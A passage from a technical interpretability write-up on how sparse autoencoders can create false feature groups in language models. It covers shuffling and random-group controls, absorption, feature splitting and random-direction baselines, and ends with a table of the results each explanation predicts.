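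A large effect on the activations does not guarantee a large effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split concept vectors into two parts. The first part, a few directions selected for their influence on output words, accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance. Swapping this part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's five most likely outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. The experiment used a proprietary model and has no known independent replication, but it shows why anyone who finds a higher signal-to-interference ratio also has to test whether it affects the output.

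### Controls and the errors they exclude

In a language model, a researcher can compare a group of related features with single features whose activation vectors are equally long. Matching the lengths excludes gains that come only from a larger signal.

Comparing against the best linear readout excludes gains that occur only because the original readout was poor. For example, overlap improves tied readouts at a fixed vector length for this reason.

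This comparison should use the signal-to-interference ratio instead of the squared error. Shi and colleagues show that for independent features of equal variance and evenly spread directions, the best linear readout reduces the squared error of the tied readout by a factor of d/m. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that is a hundredfold reduction. But for such directions, the best readout is the tied one multiplied by m/d, which shrinks signal and interference by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

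The measurement would need random groups of equally frequent features as a control, to test whether related groups do better only because they offer more readouts to choose from. A classifier with ten inputs can fit its training data more closely than a classifier with one, even if the ten features are unrelated. If random groups show the same improvement on new texts, the improvement is not caused by a relation between the features, such as the one between Christmas and snow.

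Shuffling co-activation tests this more directly. It keeps each feature's values and frequency but assigns them to inputs independently of the other features. Suppose ten features, including Christmas, always occur together on 1% of texts. Whenever Christmas is active, so are the other nine, but after shuffling, an average of only 0.09 of them are. Any gain that remains after shuffling must come from the directions or frequencies. In a toy model, shuffling before training shows whether co-activation changes the directions the network learns, while shuffling after training shows whether those directions help only when related features occur together. Shuffling the properties of real text is much harder, but a researcher can construct artificial activations from shuffled SAE values.

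A study can rule out inference from context by including texts that keep the context but omit the target. In the earlier example of overlapping members that are each active half the time, the other seasonal features raise the Christmas readout whether or not the text mentions Christmas. A study that used only texts mentioning Christmas would find a much larger signal, even though the network has become worse at detecting whether Christmas is present.

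The chess study found a similar problem. At an early layer where probes found little information about the board, an SAE still scored 0.52 at reconstructing positions. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, so the apparent success came from pieces whose positions were easy to guess.

Results should also hold across several SAE seeds, widths and sparsity settings. Otherwise, they may only reflect how one SAE happened to divide up the activations.

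### How sparse autoencoders can create false groups

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features with random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more frequent than others. The researchers trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 learned features, and counted a true feature as recovered if a learned direction overlapped with it by more than 0.8. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of which were among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

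The features in this experiment were independent. Related features create additional problems, including feature splitting, described earlier, and absorption, in which a specific learned feature takes over part of a more general one. Suppose a model represents "mentions a holiday" and "mentions Christmas" in orthogonal directions, and both have a value of 1 on every text about Christmas. An SAE could represent such a text with two learned features whose values total 2, or with one combined feature with a value of 1.41. The L1 penalty favours the combined feature, so the SAE may learn a holiday feature that is inactive on texts about Christmas, and a Christmas feature that overlaps with it by 0.71. These learned features would overlap and never be active together, even though the model's own features are orthogonal and often occur together.

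Larger SAEs do not necessarily fix absorption. Shi and colleagues report that in a benchmark of seven SAE designs, increasing the number of learned features from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse in all but one.

An SAE that allows too few active features per input can also mix related features. If one learned direction is Christmas plus 0.3 times snow, and another is snow plus 0.3 times Christmas, the two overlap by 0.55 even if the true directions are orthogonal. This error is most likely for features that occur together, so it could make addition appear coherent in many groups at once. Directions estimated from labelled texts provide a check, because they do not depend on the SAE's sparsity setting.

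Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, the experiment mentioned earlier as a warning about standard evaluations. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, they required every learned direction in the partly random SAEs to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs accounted for 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and scored about the same when used to edit facts in the model's output. However, a direction that overlaps its starting point by 0.8 can still overlap a true feature by 0.6, so these SAEs may have learned more than the constraint implies.

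A stricter version, with fixed random directions, is more informative about groups. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise properties such as sentiment or a person's profession, using either the single most informative feature or the best five. Using five features instead of one raised accuracy from 72% to 85% with an ordinary SAE, and from 69% to 80% with fixed random directions. Combining features therefore helped almost as much when the directions were random as when they were learned, so better classification from several SAE features is weak evidence that the model stores related features redundantly.

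The researchers still trained the rest of the SAE in this version, so its activations were not random. Other tests may distinguish this version better from an ordinary SAE. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues (2025) found SAEs with fixed random directions much worse than trained ones at controlling a language model's choice between names. A study of feature groups should therefore include this baseline in both its classification and downstream tests.

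### One feature split into ten

Suppose a model has a single Christmas feature with a value of 1, and an SAE splits it into ten learned features. Each learned direction overlaps with the true direction by 0.97 and with the other nine by 0.95. If all ten are equally active, each has a value of about 0.10. Shi and colleagues cite a more extreme case from Braun and colleagues (2024), in which an SAE used 593 learned features for one direction that had almost no effect on the model beyond the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two for the same direction.

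A researcher could mistake such a split for coherent addition. Each readout is 0.97, with 0.10 from the learned feature itself and 0.87 from the other nine. Controls with random groups and shuffled co-activation would not reveal the error, because neither would show the same gain, whether the group was real or a split.

The errors are almost the same in all ten readouts, which rules out averaging. The signal-to-interference ratio is 5, the same as for the single feature that the model actually has. But a real group with an overlap of 0.95 would give the same results at this vector length.

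A researcher can detect the split by checking whether the supposed members ever vary separately. For example, suppose the SAE's descriptions suggest that one learned feature represents Christmas and another December. The researcher collects new texts that each mention only one of the two, and projects their activations onto the difference between the two learned directions. If the model had two real features with an overlap of 0.95 and values of 1, the mean projection would be 0.05 for Christmas texts and −0.05 for December texts. With 100 texts of each kind, the difference between the means would be about eleven times its standard error. If the SAE has only split one feature, the two means would be equal.

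Training other SAEs provides further evidence, because a smaller SAE may represent the same direction with one learned feature and an SAE with a different random seed may use seven. Bereska and colleagues suggest that learned features are probably splits if they always occur together, and that researchers should count only features that separate consistently across SAE sizes. This rule would also merge a real group whose members always occur together, but such a group amounts to a single feature.

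The table below gives the results expected under each explanation if unrelated features have random directions. Averaging and coherent addition occur together when the members of a group overlap moderately, so the averaging column describes orthogonal members.

| Measurement | Averaging | Coherent addition | Inference from context | Artefact: one feature split by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the errors of two members | About 0 | About c | Depends on the directions | Close to 1 |
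| Error of the average as the group grows | Falls as 1/√K | Levels off at √c times the error of one readout | Depends on the directions | Almost constant |
| Christmas readout when other members become active | No change | Rises | Rises | Rises with all the others |
| Christmas readout when the text omits Christmas but keeps the context | Falls to about 0 | Falls by Christmas's own contribution | Hardly falls | Changes only if all the others change |
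| Results from other SAE seeds and widths | Similar group | Similar group | Similar group | Number of members changes |
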